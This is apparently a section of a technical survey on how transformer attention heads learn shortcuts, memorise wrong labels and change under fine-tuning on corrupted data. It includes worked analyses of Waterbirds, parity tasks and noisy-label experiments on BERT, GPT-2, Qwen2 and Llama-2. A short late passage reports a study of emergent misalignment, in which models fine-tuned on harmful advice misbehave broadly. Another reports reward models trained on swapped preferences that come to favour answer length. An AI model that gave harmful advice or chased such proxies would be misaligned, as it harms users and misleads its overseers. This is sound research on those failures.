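Small tasks can show that a mechanism exists and that a particular component is necessary for it, because every correct answer is known and researchers can compare a model with its own earlier versions. They reveal much less about how often the mechanism occurs elsewhere. An addition model passes through its 40,000 examples roughly 600 times, which gives it ample opportunity to memorise 2,000 wrong sums, whereas a given error may appear only once in a language model's pretraining text. Real text also contains both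 recurring and unique errors, and many that fall between the two, such as a misconception that thousands of authors repeat in different words. A feed-forward layer could not produce that kind of error from the last token alone, and a model would not need to memorise each instance of it.

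## Experiments with correct labels and a misleading feature

An attention head can learn a harmful selection rule even when every training label is correct. Jiang and colleagues proved that a head may memorise noise when the signal is weak, but a shortcut can mislead it even when the true evidence is strong. Suppose most X-rays of diseased lungs in a training set also carry an annotation mark. A head that selects the mark gets most examples right, and the few X-rays of diseased lungs without a mark may have too little influence to change the rule.

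A feature that agrees with the label in training is not always harmful. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of images, then tested them on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. A classifier trained to identify the digit was right 50% of the time, compared with 96% after training on unbiased images. When the task was to identify the colour, with the digit as the misleading feature, accuracy stayed at almost 100%. Colour and digit matched equally often in both tasks, but colour is easier to learn than shape.

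A feature is easy for an attention head to learn if a single token contains it and the head can recognise that token by its position or content. When the model must combine evidence from several tokens, the head has much less signal to learn from early in training.

### A fixed position or an induction head

Kawata and colleagues studied the task of copying the token after a repeated marker. On every training sequence, the shortcut of reading the middle token works as well as an induction head. They proved that the mix of sequence lengths determines which of the two rules the model learns.

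Their model has one attention layer, which they train with one large gradient step on the value matrix and then one on a combined query-key matrix. Each token's vector includes its position and the identity of the previous token, which an ordinary transformer would need another layer to compute. After the second step, the query-key matrix contains position links, such as "from position 9, read position 5", and content links, such as "at this marker, read the token that came after the same marker earlier". The content links make the layer an induction head.

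With three fillers in each gap, training strengthens the link from position 9 to position 5. With four, it strengthens the link from position 11 to position 6 instead. Every sequence that contains a marker strengthens that marker's content link, whatever the sequence's length. Varying the length therefore spreads the training of the shortcut across many links without weakening the training of the induction head.

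Let $q_\ell$ be the share of training sequences with gaps of length $\ell$. Attention starts out uniform, so the answer initially has a weight of about $1/(2\ell)$, and long sequences push less than short ones. With one marker, the strength of the strongest position link relative to the content link is roughly

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

Kawata and colleagues call this the max-sum ratio and use it to measure diversity, with lower values meaning higher diversity. The ratio is 1 if every gap has length 3, 0.27 if lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, and 0.20 if lengths 10 to 15 are equally common. The last value is lower than the second because $1/\ell$ varies less among long gaps.

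If the data contain $m$ different markers, each needs its own content link and gets only $1/m$ of the push. By the theorem, the switch therefore occurs when $R$ is of order $1/m$. The model copies the right token for every combination of gap lengths that fits in its context if $R$ is below one constant times $1/m$, and fails on some combinations if $R$ is above another constant times $1/m$.

Meeting this condition with short sequences can require a very wide range of lengths. With ten markers and the constant set to 1, $R$ has to fall to 0.1. If the gap lengths are all equally common and start at 1, they must extend past 12,000. If they start at 10, they only have to reach 26. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so Kawata and colleagues also worked out which mixture needs the least. It uses gaps from 1 to $m$, each with a frequency proportional to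 its length. For ten markers, this mixture needs about a sixth as much compute per sequence as equal shares of the lengths from 10 to 26.

The simulations varied the shortest and longest training gaps between 3 and 15 and tested the model on sequences in which the first marker had moved. Accuracy tended to rise as the longest gap increased, and the model needed a wider range of gaps when there were more markers. Its errors included the two that the theory predicts, which are choosing the middle token and choosing the token at the position where the answer stood in the shortest training sequences. A three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, trained in the ordinary way, showed the same pattern with a more gradual switch.

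The simulations also needed far less data than the theorem for finite training sets requires. For a vocabulary of 16 tokens, two markers and gaps of three, the theorem requires over two million sequences, even ignoring its constants and logarithms, whereas the simulations used 8,192.

How far the result extends probably depends on how a model represents position. This model has to learn "read the middle" as a separate link for each length, so variety in length makes the rule harder to learn. A model whose position vectors made it easy to halve a number could learn the rule from all lengths at once, and variety might then help much less. Kawata and colleagues leave other representations of position to future work.

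### When the data contain counterexamples

Real datasets usually include some examples that contradict the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) varies the number of these counterexamples. Each input in its main task consists of five random whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is the parity (odd or even) of their sum. The shortcut is the parity of the largest number. Every label is correct, and the shortcut matches the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of the 16,384 training examples.

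The test set contained 2,048 examples in which the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. A run counted as successful if the model got all of them right in at least one check during 15,000 passes through the training data.

| Model | Successful runs, 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
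| Two layers, one head | 3 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The smallest model did worse as the shortcut became more reliable, as expected, but the two-layer models did much better. On balanced data, the two-layer models did not learn to compute the parity of the sum. The shortcut did not cause this failure, since at 50% agreement the largest number predicts the label no better than chance.

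In the one-layer, one-head models at 90% agreement, the attention weight on the largest number ended at 0.987. At that weight, the factor $s(1-s)$ from the single-head proofs is about a twentieth of its maximum, which makes the head slow to change. With two layers and two heads, the weight ended at 0.22 in successful runs and 0.62 in unsuccessful ones. Chou and Hoang averaged these weights over all heads and layers but measured them on a single test sequence, so they may not be typical of the whole dataset.

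### Does the shortcut have to saturate first?

Chou and Hoang propose that a model can stop using the shortcut once it has learned it thoroughly, which they call shortcut saturation. The model then classifies the shortcut-consistent examples correctly and confidently, so their gradients shrink, while those from the counterexamples stay large. A two-layer model can learn the true rule alongside the shortcut. In a one-layer model, the two rules compete for the same weights, and the model keeps the shortcut. Saturation does not occur on balanced data because the model never learns a shortcut.

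The main evidence is the ratio of the gradient's size on counterexamples to its size on shortcut-consistent examples at the end of training. At 90% agreement, this ratio was 8.8 for the model with one layer and one head and 16.8 for the model with two layers and two heads, with a large spread between runs. On balanced data, the ratio for the two-layer, two-head model was 0.99.

The ratio of 8.8 is weaker evidence than it seems. Chou and Hoang computed both gradients on test sets of equal size, but in training the shortcut-consistent examples outnumber the counterexamples nine to one. A model that uses only the largest number minimises its loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The gradient at the output then has a magnitude of 0.1 for each shortcut-consistent example and 0.9 for each counterexample, a ratio of 9. These gradients have opposite signs, and there are nine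 times as many shortcut-consistent examples, so they cancel exactly over the training set.

The one-layer, one-head models appear to be at this standstill. Their ratios at 50%, 70% and 90% agreement were 1.0, 2.4 and 8.8, close to the calculated values of 1.0, 2.3 and 9.0. At 90%, the two gradients also pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The two-layer models' ratios exceed 9, but in most runs these models had learned the true rule before training ended, so the final ratio cannot show what led them to it.

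Chou and Hoang say their evidence is correlational. They did not test whether altering the gradients or forcing attention away from the largest number would lead to success.

Another explanation fits the same measurements. A model has to learn which numbers are odd to use the shortcut, and it also needs this to compute the parity of the sum. Chou and Hoang measured how well the heads' outputs encode parity, on a scale that cannot exceed 0.867. In two-layer, two-head models at 90% agreement, the value was already 0.80 when the shortcut was strongest and 0.86 when the models succeeded. On balanced data it stayed around 0.28, probably because no single number predicts the label there. So the shortcut may help by teaching the model part of the true computation, whether or not its gradients vanish. Training a model on balanced data, starting with number vectors that already encode parity, could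 test this.

Imbalance also helped in other tasks, but depth helped less consistently. When the shortcut was the parity of the first number, imbalance again raised the two-layer, two-head model from 0 to 23 successful runs. Chou and Hoang also replaced parity with the remainder after division by three, for which chance agreement is 33%. With the first number as the shortcut, the same model succeeded in 28 runs at 15% agreement and 27 at 50%, but in none at 33%. But with the largest number as the shortcut, the best two-layer result was 8 of 30, while a one-layer, one-head model reached 15. When the numbers in the original task ran only from 0 to 10, two-layer, two-head models succeeded in all ten runs even on balanced data.

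With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at 90% agreement reached a perfect score, but 15 of those later fell back to the shortcut.

### What this means for balancing data

The standard advice is to balance the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, or to give more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. This works well on Waterbirds, a dataset where 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares methods by their accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, on which each does worst. Ordinary training scores 62.6%, and Group DRO, which concentrates on whichever combination has the highest loss, scores 90.6%.

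The two findings are compatible if the difficulty of the true rule matters. Image classifiers for Waterbirds usually start from a network already trained to recognise many objects, so balancing only has to make the classifier rely more on the bird than on the background. Chou and Hoang's models are trained from scratch, and on balanced data no single number helps them predict the label on its own. Chou and Hoang did not test Group DRO or any other balancing method, so their result justifies caution in tasks of this kind but not abandoning balancing elsewhere.

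Last-layer retraining relearns only the final layer of a trained network on balanced data, so it doesn't change attention. If this makes a vision transformer more reliable, its attention heads must already have been passing on enough information about the true feature. But for one small vision transformer, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that worst-group accuracy varied greatly depending on whether the researchers balanced the data by removing, repeating or reweighting examples.

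### Why a counterexample looks like a wrong label

A model that reads only the largest number cannot distinguish Chou and Hoang's data at 90% agreement from data in which the label is the parity of the largest number and the flip rate is 0.1. Whether the 10% of examples where the label and that parity disagree are errors or valuable evidence depends on what the label is supposed to mean, which the loss does not specify.

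The loss on an example depends only on the model's prediction and the label. Two Waterbirds images could both have water in the background and the label "landbird", even though one shows a landbird and the other a mislabelled waterbird. A model that relies on the background might give "landbird" a probability of 0.01 for both, so both would have a loss of 4.6. Both also belong to a small minority that the other examples outweigh.

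The landbird resembles thousands of other training images with the same label, so a model that learns to recognise landbirds will fit it. No recurring feature supports the wrong label on the waterbird, so the model can fit that image only by memorising it. The two images' losses can therefore be used to distinguish them once the model has learned the true feature, but by then the shortcut is much less of a problem.

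A model may also memorise the correctly labelled examples that contradict the misleading feature. Experiments in *FairDropout* (2025) suggest that classifiers fit these examples through a small number of neurons, much as Du and colleagues' addition model stored its wrong sums. Switching off those neurons improved test accuracy on the worst-performing group in about three quarters of cases.

A common remedy for wrong labels is to drop the high-loss examples and train on the rest, whereas several remedies for shortcuts give the high-loss examples more weight.

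Nam and colleagues exploited the resemblance. They trained one network with a loss designed for noisy labels, which multiplies an example's usual gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.95$ keeps 96% of its gradient, while one with $p = 0.05$ keeps only 12%. Reducing the influence of surprising labels made the network rely more on the shortcut. They trained a second network alongside it, giving more weight to the examples that the first network fitted poorly. On digits whose colour matched the label in 99.5% of training images, this method raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35% to 63%.

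### Filtering by loss

The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, of which 240 are counterexamples to the background rule. As a simplification, suppose labels flip at random and the model relies entirely on the background. A filter that removes high-loss examples would then remove the mislabelled ordinary images and the correctly labelled counterexamples. It would keep the mislabelled counterexamples, which have a low loss because their wrong labels match the background.

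The last two columns give worst-group accuracies that Jo and colleagues report for Group DRO and AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples.

| Flip rate | Mislabelled ordinary images | Correct counterexamples | Counterexamples as a share of high-loss images | Group DRO | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 240 | 100% | 90.6% | 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 456 | 216 | 32% | 72.9% | 58.7% |
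| 0.2 | 911 | 192 | 17% | 54.3% | 61.2% |
| 0.3 | 1,367 | 168 | 11% | 52.2% | 52.9% |

At a flip rate of 0.1, dropping every high-loss image would remove 456 mislabelled images and all 216 correctly labelled counterexamples, but keep the 24 mislabelled counterexamples. The background would then match the label in every remaining image, turning a 95% shortcut into a perfect one. In Chou and Hoang's task, the same filter would delete all the examples from which a model can learn not to rely on the shortcut.

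Giving the high-loss images more weight has the opposite problem, since about two thirds of them have wrong labels at a flip rate of 0.1. This fits the sharp drop in AFR's accuracy. Group DRO's accuracy also drops, even though it uses group information. If it forms the groups from the noisy labels, the group "waterbird on land" contains about 39 real waterbirds and 1,049 landbirds at a flip rate of 0.3. The same weakness appeared in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022), where all but one of the methods tested did worse than ordinary training as label noise increased.

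Real models rarely rely entirely on a shortcut, so real filters lose fewer counterexamples than this calculation suggests. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested methods for choosing a small training subset on convolutional image networks and the language model BERT. Two common scores, one based on the model's error and one on its uncertainty, identified counterexamples better than chance on all five datasets in their main comparison, so keeping only the easy examples tends to exclude counterexamples. But keeping the difficult examples did not reliably produce a robust model, even when it made the subset less biased. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) add that such scores largely reflect the shortcut rather than how hard the true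 feature is to learn.

Loss is a reasonable filter for most correctly labelled examples. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) found that when half the labels in a dataset of food images and text were wrong, only 11% of the correctly labelled examples had a loss above the median. Its proposed method, which does not rely on loss alone, kept 56% of these high-loss examples.

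Small-loss methods can also lose entire classes. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested one on skin images with 20% label noise and traced its failure to its early decisions. The method had discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. The discarded examples were rare cases rather than counterexamples to a known shortcut, but the filter treats both in the same way.

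Dropping difficult training examples can make a classifier rely less on a misleading feature. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained a classifier to tell men from women on photographs in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The classifier learned to treat glasses as a sign of a man. Removing a small share of the most difficult images from each class greatly improved its accuracy on women with glasses.

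Another of their experiments suggests why. They drew a line across 100 training images of one class, 0.2% of the training set. When these were the easiest images, the network ended up ignoring the line, but when they were the hardest, it misclassified nearly every test image of another class that had the line. The attention gradient suggests that a transformer would behave the same way, because an example with weak true evidence keeps a high loss and continues to push attention towards anything that agrees with its label.

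The filter worked on the photographs partly because the training data had no women with glasses for it to remove. Mulchandani and Kim found that when a shortcut is strong, as in Waterbirds, the most difficult examples are mostly those without it, so the same filter would do harm. For Waterbirds, they instead used group labels to drop the most difficult of the images consistent with the shortcut, which raised worst-group accuracy from 75% to 91%.

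### Information that the loss lacks

Methods that handle both shortcuts and wrong labels use information besides the current loss. Jo and colleagues use a small reference set with correct labels and known backgrounds. Their method gives a training image more weight if a pretrained network represents it similarly to reference counterexamples with the same label. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" looks unlike the reference waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight. At a label flip rate of 0.3, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 85.3%.

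The method also worked when only the counterexamples had wrong labels. With 60% of them mislabelled, it scored 78.3%, while a method that corrects labels by comparing neighbouring examples scored 7.5%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) instead estimates how each training example affects performance on a trusted set. Its method gave almost all mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero.

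Both approaches require somebody to know the shortcut in advance and collect examples that contradict it. Methods that use signals from training don't require this, but they are less precise. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracks the model's confidence over time, because confidence in a correct label usually rises faster than confidence in any other class, even for difficult examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged 462 Waterbirds images as likely counterexamples. These included 70% of the real counterexamples, but nearly two thirds of the flagged images were false positives.

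Filters for language-model training text face a similar trade-off. They remove text that looks unusual, and *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) warns that this can also remove program code, minority languages and highly technical writing. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in such a large corpus, so a trusted reference set is much harder to build than for four combinations of bird and background.

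## Training full-size models on deliberately corrupted datasets

Researchers who train full-size models on corrupted data usually do so after pretraining. By then, the attention heads have learned selection rules from a large amount of ordinary text or images, and the corrupted data can only modify those rules. In the proofs, a head starts from zero or random weights and learns its first rule from the corrupted data. This difference may help explain why wrong labels seem to change attention so little in pretrained models, although there are several other possible explanations.

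### Three phases of fine-tuning

In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to recognise names in text. They shuffled up to half of the training labels and tracked the model's performance during training.

BERT's performance on training and validation data rose quickly in the first phase, called fitting. In the settling phase that followed, performance on both changed little for several epochs (passes through the training data), and BERT reproduced the wrong labels less often than random guessing would have. It then began to memorise them, and validation performance fell. With 30% label noise, validation performance in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels.

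Tänzer and colleagues attribute this mostly to pretraining, because a BERT with random starting weights had no settling phase. But a pretrained image network memorised wrong labels straight away, so pretraining doesn't guarantee a settling phase. Pretraining may not be necessary either, since the addition model Du and colleagues trained from scratch also gave correct sums for a long time before memorising the wrong ones. Addition follows an exact rule, which probably makes exceptions easier to ignore than in name recognition.

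BERT resists wrong labels but also has trouble learning rare classes, because a model that learns mainly from frequent patterns treats a few correct labels for a rare class much like a few errors. BERT needed about 25 examples of a class before it predicted that class at all, and about 100 to do so with some accuracy.

The errors in these experiments were also random. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Dawei Zhu and colleagues found in 2022 that BERT is much less robust to realistic label errors, which depend on the input, than to random ones.

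### Three language models, three kinds of noise

Tänzer and colleagues recorded predictions and losses, while *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) also compares attention weights in models fine-tuned on clean and corrupted data. The models, all small by current standards, are GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B (500 million) and Llama-2-7B (7 billion). The tasks were classifying the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage and translating English into French.

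The experiments corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the 10,000 training examples (20,000 for translation) and tested every model on 1,000 clean examples. In question answering, a "flipped" label was the answer to a different question. The scores below are accuracy for sentiment, F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) for question answering, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

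| Task | Model | Clean data | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
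| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong labels did the most damage. When 40% of the labels were wrong, Qwen2's sentiment classification accuracy was not much better than chance, while typing errors in 40% of the reviews lowered it by 0.2 points. Grammar errors had an equally small effect.

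Some individual results are hard to believe. Llama-2 classified sentiment better with 30% wrong labels than with 20% or none. Its question-answering score fell to 52.2 and then recovered to 73.9 as the share of wrong labels rose. Typing errors apparently raised GPT-2's question-answering score by more than eight points, although its other scores on that task with corrupted inputs were all within a point of the clean result.

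The likely reason is variation between runs. Three further Llama-2 runs on sentiment with 40% wrong labels, differing only in random seed, reached accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The last figure is far below chance for two classes, but the model didn't necessarily learn to reverse the labels, because the scoring requires the generated text to match the label, and Llama-2 scored only 1.1% before fine-tuning. With a spread this wide, single runs can't show whether 30% wrong labels are worse than 20%.

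GPT-2's drop to 75.5% accuracy may also overstate the harm from random errors, because the figure appears to come from a run in which the labels of the most influential training examples were flipped. When the same number of labels were flipped at random, accuracy was 82.3%.

The instability near a 40% flip rate may arise because a small error in the model's raw scores is then enough to reverse its answer. If labels flip at random, the best prediction of a training label at this rate gives the true class a probability of 0.6. The raw scores for the two classes then differ by only $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, compared with 1.39 at a flip rate of 20%. Accuracy could therefore fall a long way without much change in which tokens the model attends to.

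### Two measures of attention

The first measure compares the attention weights of the clean and the noisy model at the same reading position. If the clean model gives token $t$ the weight $s_t$ and the noisy model gives it $\tilde s_t$, their divergence is

$$D = \sum_t s_t \ln\frac{s_t}{\tilde s_t}$$

The first measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the attention weights are identical and grows as they differ more. The second, Spearman's rank correlation, ignores the size of the weights and compares only the order of the tokens that get the most attention. It is 1 if the order is the same. For each layer, the study averaged both measures over all test inputs, heads and reading positions.

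Wrong labels usually changed attention more than damaged inputs did, mainly in the early layers of the two smaller models and in the early and middle layers of Llama-2. But the changes were very small, and the ranking of tokens by attention stayed nearly the same.

The token vectors in the later layers changed much more than attention did. The study measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if the test inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another in both models. Two clean models trained with different seeds scored at least 0.89, while the clean and noisy models scored between 0.11 and 0.42. The study gives no such baseline for attention, so the small changes there could be effects of the wrong labels or could be no larger than the difference between two clean runs.

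*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* concludes that noise mainly changes the feed-forward layers. This is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it by disabling or swapping layers. Training also changed the value matrices, at least in Qwen2 and Llama-2, so the attention layers may have contributed even though the weights they assigned to tokens were stable.

### Retraining only the last attention layer

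Sakamoto and Sato took pretrained versions of BERT and ViT, a transformer for images, reset the weights in the last attention layer and trained only these. Attention therefore had to handle the wrong labels with little help from other layers. They trained for 2,000 epochs with a label flip rate of 10%. Each entry below gives the final training loss, then the test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

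| Dataset | 20 examples | 200 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.00, 88.5% | 0.01, 90.0% | 0.03, 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.00, 95.9% | 0.07, 95.1% | 0.12, 95.1% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 0.00, 76.2% | 0.00, 78.5% | 0.02, 81.0% |
| BreastMNIST (breast scans) | 0.07, 74.1% | 0.14, 77.1% | – |
| AG-news (news topics) | 0.00, 83.6% | 0.00, 82.2% | 0.00, 77.6% |
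| TREC (types of question) | 0.00, 80.1% | 0.02, 78.3% | 0.05, 78.5% |

On MNIST, the layer fitted nearly all its training labels, and more data improved test accuracy even though it brought more wrong labels. Sakamoto and Sato consider this close to benign overfitting. On AG-news, the layer fitted every label at all three training-set sizes, but test accuracy fell by six points as the set grew, which they consider harmful. On CIFAR-10 and TREC, the layer fitted its training labels less closely when there were more of them, which matches their theorem in one respect.

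The AG-news result is hard to reconcile with the theory. More examples should strengthen the signal relative to the memorised noise, but only if the noise doesn't recur. Noise does recur in news articles, so memorising 100 wrong labels could do more harm than memorising two. Sakamoto and Sato did not run the same test with clean labels, but 1,000 correct labels are unlikely to have produced a worse classifier than 20.

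They also write that the layer did not overfit on BreastMNIST, but the training loss makes this doubtful. With two classes and 10% wrong labels, a model that cannot tell which labels are wrong has an average loss of at least 0.33, assuming the usual cross-entropy loss. The reported losses of 0.07 and 0.14 are well below this, so the layer must have memorised some of the wrong labels. The same applies to CIFAR-10 with 1,000 examples, where the loss was 0.12 and the minimum is about 0.54 if wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes.

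These tests show that a single attention layer can memorise wrong labels in real data, but not how it does so, because the results are losses and accuracies rather than attention weights.

### Damaged images and other attention formulas

If a head can learn to attend to the wrong tokens, limiting how strongly it can select any token might help. *Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five attention formulas in vision transformers trained on foggy images with correct labels, and found doubly stochastic attention the most robust. Ordinary softmax makes the weights each token assigns sum to one. Doubly stochastic attention also makes the weights each token receives sum to one, by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the attention matrix until both conditions roughly hold.

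With softmax, ten image patches could each give half of their attention to the same noisy patch, which would then receive a total of 5. With doubly stochastic attention, the total is 1, so the ten patches give the noisy patch an average weight of only 0.1. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues also cite earlier theory that scaling both the rows and columns of a similarity matrix works better than scaling only the rows when some data points are noisier than others. It is less clear whether that theory applies to trained transformers.

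The constraint also limits useful selection. In the simplified image classifier of Jiang and colleagues, each token serves as a query once and the model averages the attention outputs, so a token's influence depends on the total attention it receives. If that total is always 1, the output is the unweighted average of the token scores, and attention cannot favour either the signal or the noise. A deeper network avoids this because its feed-forward layers process each position's mixture before the model combines the positions.

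The measured gains were small. The table compares doubly stochastic attention with softmax in models trained on foggy images and tested on clear ones. The percentages in brackets express each accuracy as a share of the accuracy that the same formula achieved after training on clear images.

| Dataset | Softmax, clear training | Doubly stochastic, clear training | Softmax, foggy training | Doubly stochastic, foggy training |
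|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 88.0% | 81.0% (91.4%) | 81.0% (92.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 59.2% | 49% (75.4%) | 46% (77.7%) |
| Imagenette | 77% | 75.3% | 70% (90.9%) | 68.5% (91.0%) |

When only the training images were foggy, doubly stochastic attention kept a larger share of its accuracy on every dataset because it started lower, but it never had the higher accuracy. When the test images were foggy too, it had the highest accuracy of all five formulas on two of the three datasets. Across the settings with foggy training images, it led the next best formula by 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points of relative accuracy. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues chose fog after tests with random pixel noise had shown little difference between the formulas, so the advantage may not extend to other kinds of damage.

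Linear attention, a faster approximation of standard attention, fell to 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on foggy images. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so this looks like a numerical failure rather than a bad selection rule. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues attribute it to unstable gradients.

Random pixel noise may also have little effect on attention itself. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) measured entropy, which is high if a head spreads its attention widely and low if it concentrates on a few patches. Fine-tuning on blurred images reduced the difference in entropy between clear and blurred inputs. With pixel noise, the original and fine-tuned models differed mainly in layers 2 to 5. But entropy would not change if a head moved all its attention from one patch to another, because its attention would be just as concentrated.

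### Wrong answers that follow a rule

The strongest evidence that bad data can redirect attention in a pretrained language model comes from *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025). Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the same model used in the April 2026 experiments, but they looked at individual attention heads.

The task used sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", which should continue with "Rebecca". Earlier research had found which attention heads in GPT-2 solve this. At the last word, "name mover" heads attend to Rebecca and copy the name into the output. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers away from Mark, the repeated name.

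In one corrupted dataset, the sentences ended with "Mark" instead. After five epochs, the model's raw output score for the correct name had gone from an average of 3.55 above the score for the repeated name to 11.06 below it. The name mover heads' attention had changed, and they now promoted the repeated name. Chhabra and colleagues then put the corrupted model's attention weights into the original model, one head at a time, and recorded how the output changed. The effects were concentrated in the heads known to perform this task, which is direct evidence that the new attention weights mattered. Further training on correct sentences restored the original behaviour.

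In a second dataset, the sentences ended with a random name that had not appeared before. The name mover heads stopped copying, and the S-inhibition heads began to suppress both names. After three epochs, the model still ranked the correct name first in one example sentence, with a score of 21.70, but it gave 21.40 to "Elizabeth", which was not in the sentence. The attention of important heads can therefore change considerably before the model's top answer changes.

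Unlike random label flips, these wrong answers follow a rule. A head can fit "repeat the subject" in every sentence by attending to a different name. If a head's output is near zero, flipping a share $\eta$ of the labels at random multiplies the average gradient on a token's attention score by $1 - 2\eta$. At a flip rate of 40%, this factor is 0.2, so training still pushes attention towards the signal token, but with a fifth of the strength. Under random flips, only memorising individual examples would lead a head to attend to something else.

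### Harmful instructions and wrong preferences

Harmful advice is another kind of training data with consistent faults. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three versions of the language model Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on harmful advice. Such models may also behave badly in unrelated conversations, which is known as emergent misalignment. The study traced how much individual attention heads contributed to this behaviour in each version. Replacing the outputs of five selected heads with those from the original model reduced the bad behaviour more than doing the same for matched random heads. The experiment doesn't distinguish changes in what these heads attend to from changes in what they pass on.

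Developers train reward models, which score a language model's answers, on people's comparisons of two answers. A preference label is wrong when it marks the worse answer as better. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models with up to half of these labels swapped. Swapping 16% of the labels in the smaller model's training data, or 33% in the larger model's, halved the average difference in score between the better and the worse answer. When half were swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, and the scores followed answer length more closely than after clean training. This resembles a shortcut, but a model can respond to length in many ways, so the result doesn't show which tokens its attention heads read.

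No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured attention weights after training on wrong preference labels or wrong instruction responses.

### Why proofs and measurements disagree

In the simulation by Magen and colleagues, the head almost stopped attending to the signal token in mislabelled training examples. The April 2026 measurements showed almost no change in attention at flip rates several times as high, but they were taken on clean test inputs. This difference explains part of the conflict, because attention in the simulation also hardly changed on new inputs, as it should under benign overfitting.

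This cannot explain everything, because Qwen2 classified only 57.7% of those clean test inputs correctly. If wrong attention caused the errors, it should have been visible on those inputs. Either something else caused them, such as the small margins between the two classes, or the measures failed to detect the wrong attention.

Averaging could easily have hidden a change in what a single head selects. Suppose one of GPT-2's twelve heads in a layer reverses its weights on two words, from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, at the last position of a review, where the model produces its answer. The divergence at that position is 0.83, but the average over twelve heads and 200 reading positions is 0.0003. If an attention sink on the first token takes 90% of the attention and the two words share the rest in the same proportions as before, the average falls to 0.00003. The rank correlation would also hide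 most of the change, since it is averaged over the same heads and positions.

Chhabra and colleagues found large changes in a few heads of the same model, which supports this explanation. Their results don't prove that random flips have such concentrated effects, because the wrong answers in their data followed a rule.

Pretraining probably slows the change in attention. The gradient contains the factor $s(1-s)$, so other things being equal, a wrong label produces a gradient about 25 times smaller in a pretrained head that gives one token a weight of 0.99 than in a new head with equal weights on two tokens. The sentiment and question-answering models also trained for only two or three epochs, so they may have stopped before memorising many wrong labels, as in BERT's settling phase. But GPT-2's name mover heads changed within a few epochs even though they were pretrained, so pretraining doesn't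 rule out a change.

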